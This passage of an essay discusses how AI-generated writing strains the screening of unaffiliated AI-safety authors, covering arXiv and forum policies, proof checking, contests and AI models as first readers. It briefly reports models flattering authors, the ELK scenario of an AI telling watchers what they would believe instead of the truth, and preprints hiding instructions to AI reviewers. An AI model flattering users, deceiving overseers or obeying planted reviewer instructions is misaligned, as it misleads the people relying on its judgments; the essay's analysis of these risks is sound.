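Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions as a result. They didn't test this prediction, but a daily reader of the EA Forum described something close to it in *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*. The reader wanted to give new users a chance, but found that long, complicated posts by brand-new users with no upvotes were usually entirely AI-generated. The reader found it tiring to read even the titles of the day's 15 to 20 posts.

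AI may also help readers find unknown authors. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened somewhat newer and less-cited papers, compared with people who came through Google. The change in age was only about two months, but a search tool that selects papers by their content gives unknown authors a chance they don't get from readers who choose by name.

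### What arXiv changed

arXiv has tightened its rules three times since autumn 2025. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer reviewed and accepted them. The reason, which TechYes (2026) quotes, was that language models had made such papers "relatively easy to churn out on demand". Most of the review articles arXiv received were little more than annotated bibliographies. In a statement quoted on Slashdot (2025), arXiv said this was technically not a change of policy, because it had never listed either type among the content it accepts. Ordinary research papers are exempt.

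This matters a lot to unaffiliated writers on AI safety, because many of them write position papers. An essay arguing that nobody can control advanced AI would probably count as one. The rule also complicates publishing in the new Alignment Journal, which normally requires a preprint before considering a paper, because arXiv posts a position paper only after it has been accepted. The author would have to use another repository the journal accepts, or turn part of the argument into a research result. The auditor's count of wrong answers that got past five verifiers would qualify as a research result, unlike an essay on why verification is hopeless.

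Other repositories have restricted the subject itself. Cohen (2026), who directs the social science repository SocArXiv, reports that in November 2025 it stopped accepting papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI for about three months, to reduce the moderators' workload. They still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case. A rule like this treats professors and outsiders alike, but it rejects good theories along with bad ones.

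arXiv's second change concerned endorsement. Before 21 January 2026, an email address from a recognised university or research institution was enough for a first-time submitter. Now, according to a news report reposted by Library Learning Space (2026), first-time submitters need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described a rising tide of fraudulent submissions. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, authors may also get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

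The new arXiv rule mainly affects affiliated authors, because unaffiliated authors generally needed an endorser already. A newly appointed lecturer may now need one too. But endorsers will probably get more requests, and an independent researcher with a co-authored paper still can't qualify automatically without an institutional address. arXiv now relies less on affiliation alone and more on past papers and personal contacts, which outsiders may find as hard to get as an affiliation.

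arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or see the paper, and to refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. They don't have to check whether the paper is right. arXiv suggests seeking an endorser among the people whose papers one cites, and discourages sending requests to many people. The auditor could therefore ask the researcher whose work on correlated errors she discusses. Moderators may reject her paper even if it is endorsed.

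The third change is a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, which Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) quotes his reminder that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Using AI is still allowed. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", and CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of nonexistent references and a leftover AI-generated instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to Particle News, a moderator must document the problem, a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

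A made-up reference is a fault in the paper itself, so this rule doesn't depend on who the author is. But a ban hurts outsiders more, because they may have no other way to reach academics, while a professor still has colleagues, seminars and conferences. Authors can easily avoid the ban by looking up every reference. Tay, a librarian, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that these tools, unlike chatbots, almost never invent papers. They do sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, and the only way to notice this is to read the paper.

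Research integrity experts told Times Higher Education that arXiv may be unable to enforce the rule at scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Even perfect enforcement would not solve most of the screening problem, because a worthless theory can have accurate references.

### LessWrong's rules for newcomers

LessWrong's ban on AI text in first submissions doesn't apply to established users. The forum's earlier guideline for them was to spend at least one minute per 50 words of AI-assisted writing, and authors also had to vouch for the result. At that rate a 3,000-word post takes at least an hour, which restores some of the effort that good prose used to require, but moderators can't see how long an author spent.

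In their 2026 update, the moderators admitted that they had enforced a de facto ban on AI writing "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Under the new rules, everybody must put AI text in marked blocks that name the model, including text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Light editing is exempt, as are code and research done with AI help. Software rejects posts that look too much like unmarked AI writing, now including those by established users. A newcomer's post is still unlikely to be approved if it is mostly marked AI text.

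The moderators' main reason was that readers want to know what the author believes. When someone asks why a writer is so confident of a claim, it is a bad sign if the writer didn't write the sentence and doesn't really agree with it.

Neel Nanda, whose grokking post arXiv had rejected, often dictates a draft, has a language model turn it into prose in his own style and then edits the result. He pointed out that, by his reading of the new rules, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as AI writing. A moderator replied that the detector had scored all four posts he listed at 0.0 and that none needed a label. Nanda could settle this in a public conversation with people who knew his work, but an unknown writer with the same habits and a higher score would be rejected automatically and have to persuade a stranger. The moderators added that experienced users also misjudge their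 AI-assisted writing, though less often than newcomers.

LessWrong doesn't seem to publish how many posts it rejects. One critic of the new policy counted about 12 posts that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing in six months, compared with 507 posts accepted in February 2026 alone. The critic didn't count rejections made by software, which were most of the rejections for AI writing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many newcomers the rule turns away.

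In *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), a moderator concluded that how strict moderators should be depends on how many new people are arriving. The same post can therefore be accepted in a year with few newcomers and rejected in a year with many.

The EA Forum tried asking authors to disclose AI use. Some people who had used none, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary statements. Some low-effort AI posts began with a false assurance that the author had substantially edited them. In July 2026 the moderators decided to label posts automatically with a detector instead. A detector can identify AI prose even when the author hides it, but it doesn't measure the quality of the ideas, and it may count against someone who needed a model's help to write in English.

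### Tests for a theory developed with AI

Some newcomers have used a language model to develop their theory as well as to write it up, and have received replies from the model calling the theory a breakthrough. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a LessWrong post, describes the typical case. The person has no peer-reviewed work in the area, has talked to the model at length, and has a theory that combines several fields and uses new terms. Words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum" are common. The person may be puzzled that experts don't reply.

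The post proposes three steps:

1. Give the theory to a leading model in a fresh account with no memory of earlier conversations. Don't say whose it is, ask whether it is valid and new, and decide beforehand how much weight the answer will get.
2. State a specific hypothesis with numbers, publicly record what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evaluation and the data, and politely ask for feedback.

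The fresh account matters because models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. The post also warns against taking the criticism back to the original model, which will probably explain it away. A commenter suggested asking for earlier work on the same idea instead of asking whether the idea is new, since models are too ready to say that it is.

Several readers objected to the second step. One pointed out that scientists also make observations, build instruments and explain existing results, so a theory can be scientific without an experiment. The writer agreed with much of this but feared that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception. The objection is important for theories about future AI systems, because there may be nothing to experiment on yet. An author can still test one claim on today's systems, as the auditor did.

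One commenter recognised his own project in the list of warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". He wrote that he had mainly used AI to organise his reasoning and that the experts he contacted never replied. He decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it. His experience shows how a list of warning signs can discourage people with sound ideas, though it doesn't show that his own theory was good. The post says that AI involvement alone is no reason to dismiss an idea.

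### Proofs that a computer can check

Once Lean has checked a proof, readers don't need to know or trust its author. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it hadn't made public, many of them with Lean proofs. Human referees could hardly check that many. If two specialists spent four days on each manuscript, roughly what Zhang's theorem on prime gaps took, the work would add up to about 23 person-years. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal check could contain errors, so mathematicians can also use the Lean proofs to decide which manuscripts to look at first.

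People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, and check that the file doesn't assume anything extra. This is far less work than following the proof, but disagreements in AI safety are usually about these parts. Suppose someone proves in Lean that no advanced AI is controllable, and defines "controllable" to mean that people can predict its every effect exactly. Even a thermostat isn't controllable by that definition, so the proof may be valid without showing that advanced AI is uncontrollable in the ordinary sense.

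Landry's theory has the same difficulty. Lean could check the toy model of self-spreading harmful parts, but it couldn't show that real controls will miss some of those parts completely. Formal proof can screen mathematical claims well, but it can't settle whether they apply to the world.

### Prizes and contests

A contest with a fixed format can give judges a specific question to ask about every entry. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. In the center's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief may have tampered with the cameras. If people train the AI to give answers they agree with, it may learn to give the answer that someone watching the screens would believe, even when it knows the diamond is gone.

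Entrants had to propose a training method that would avoid this, and the judges looked for a plausible case in which it would fail. They received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody solved the problem, but about one entrant in six won a prize for an idea the judges considered worth developing.

The contest's format let judges reject a proposal by giving a counterexample, without judging its author. Entrants had to learn the centre's terms and assumptions from a long report, so they did much of the work of translating their ideas into those terms. The contest took place before ChatGPT existed, and a repeat would probably attract many fluent entries that recycle old ideas. Judges could reject those quickly if they already had counterexamples, but a new and complicated mistake would still take time to find.

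*Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) provides better evidence that contests can help outsiders. It covers 166 scientific problems that companies' laboratories had posted publicly, with more than 12,000 scientists taking part. The companies judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them. People were more likely to win when their expertise was further from the problem's field, and women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani considered more marginal in science, did better than men.

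This doesn't mean that outsiders are better at science in general. The companies presumably posted problems that their own specialists had failed to solve with the usual approaches. People from distant fields also chose which problems to attempt, and may have entered only when they had a promising idea. Most importantly, a laboratory can often test whether a proposed chemical process works. Contests in AI safety theory would need problems with a similarly clear test. The 2022 contest came closest to this with its search for counterexamples.

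### New venues

A new venue can help unknown authors if its editors have to find somebody to read each paper, as Zhang's editor did. The Alignment Journal could help unknown authors in this way if they can meet its preprint requirement.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, took the opposite approach and required AI writing. Trehan's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to have AI systems carry out research by themselves, and a paper from this work that the conference accepted. Nobody has to hide a model's help at such a venue. Acceptance probably does little for an unknown author's reputation so far, because few academics know how well the conference selects papers.

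### AI models as first readers

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest using language models to check claims and flag inconsistent methods, so that editors can judge papers by substance. Team member Mathijs de Vaan told AIChE for *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that their next step was to see whether models can identify the more rigorous articles.

An AI reader could be useful without being very accurate. Suppose it passes 80% of good theories, whoever wrote them, and the researcher spends five minutes on each of its reports. If it passes fewer than about 11% of bad theories, she will spend less time per good outsider theory than if she judged by names. There seem to be no published measurements of either rate for unusual theories by unknown authors.

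The best-known evidence concerns ordinary papers and an old model, GPT-4. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers. About 31% of its points matched a reviewer's for papers in Nature journals and 39% for ICLR papers. Two human reviewers matched each other about as often, at 29% and 35%. This overlap doesn't show that the model's comments were right, and a model that imitates reviewers may also imitate their preference for familiar work.

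Some models also flatter authors more than others. In 2025, after trying the first test on more cases, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Google's Gemini because it flattered authors too readily, even with a carefully neutral prompt. Newer models may do better or worse.

Authors can also exploit an AI reader. If it has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad theory in each new conversation, an author who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one favourable report, so readers should run the check themselves and ignore any report the author supplies. They should also look for hidden text. In 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 arXiv preprints containing concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments.

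Researchers could measure a model's errors by giving it the disguised sound papers suggested earlier for testing human readers, along with papers that have known mistakes. This would be far cheaper than using people. A model could also read the theories people have already rejected. If it ranked the researcher's reject pile and she read only the top ten, she would spend 100 hours instead of 1,900 and might find the good one. She should also read a few chosen at random, or she would never learn what the model misses.
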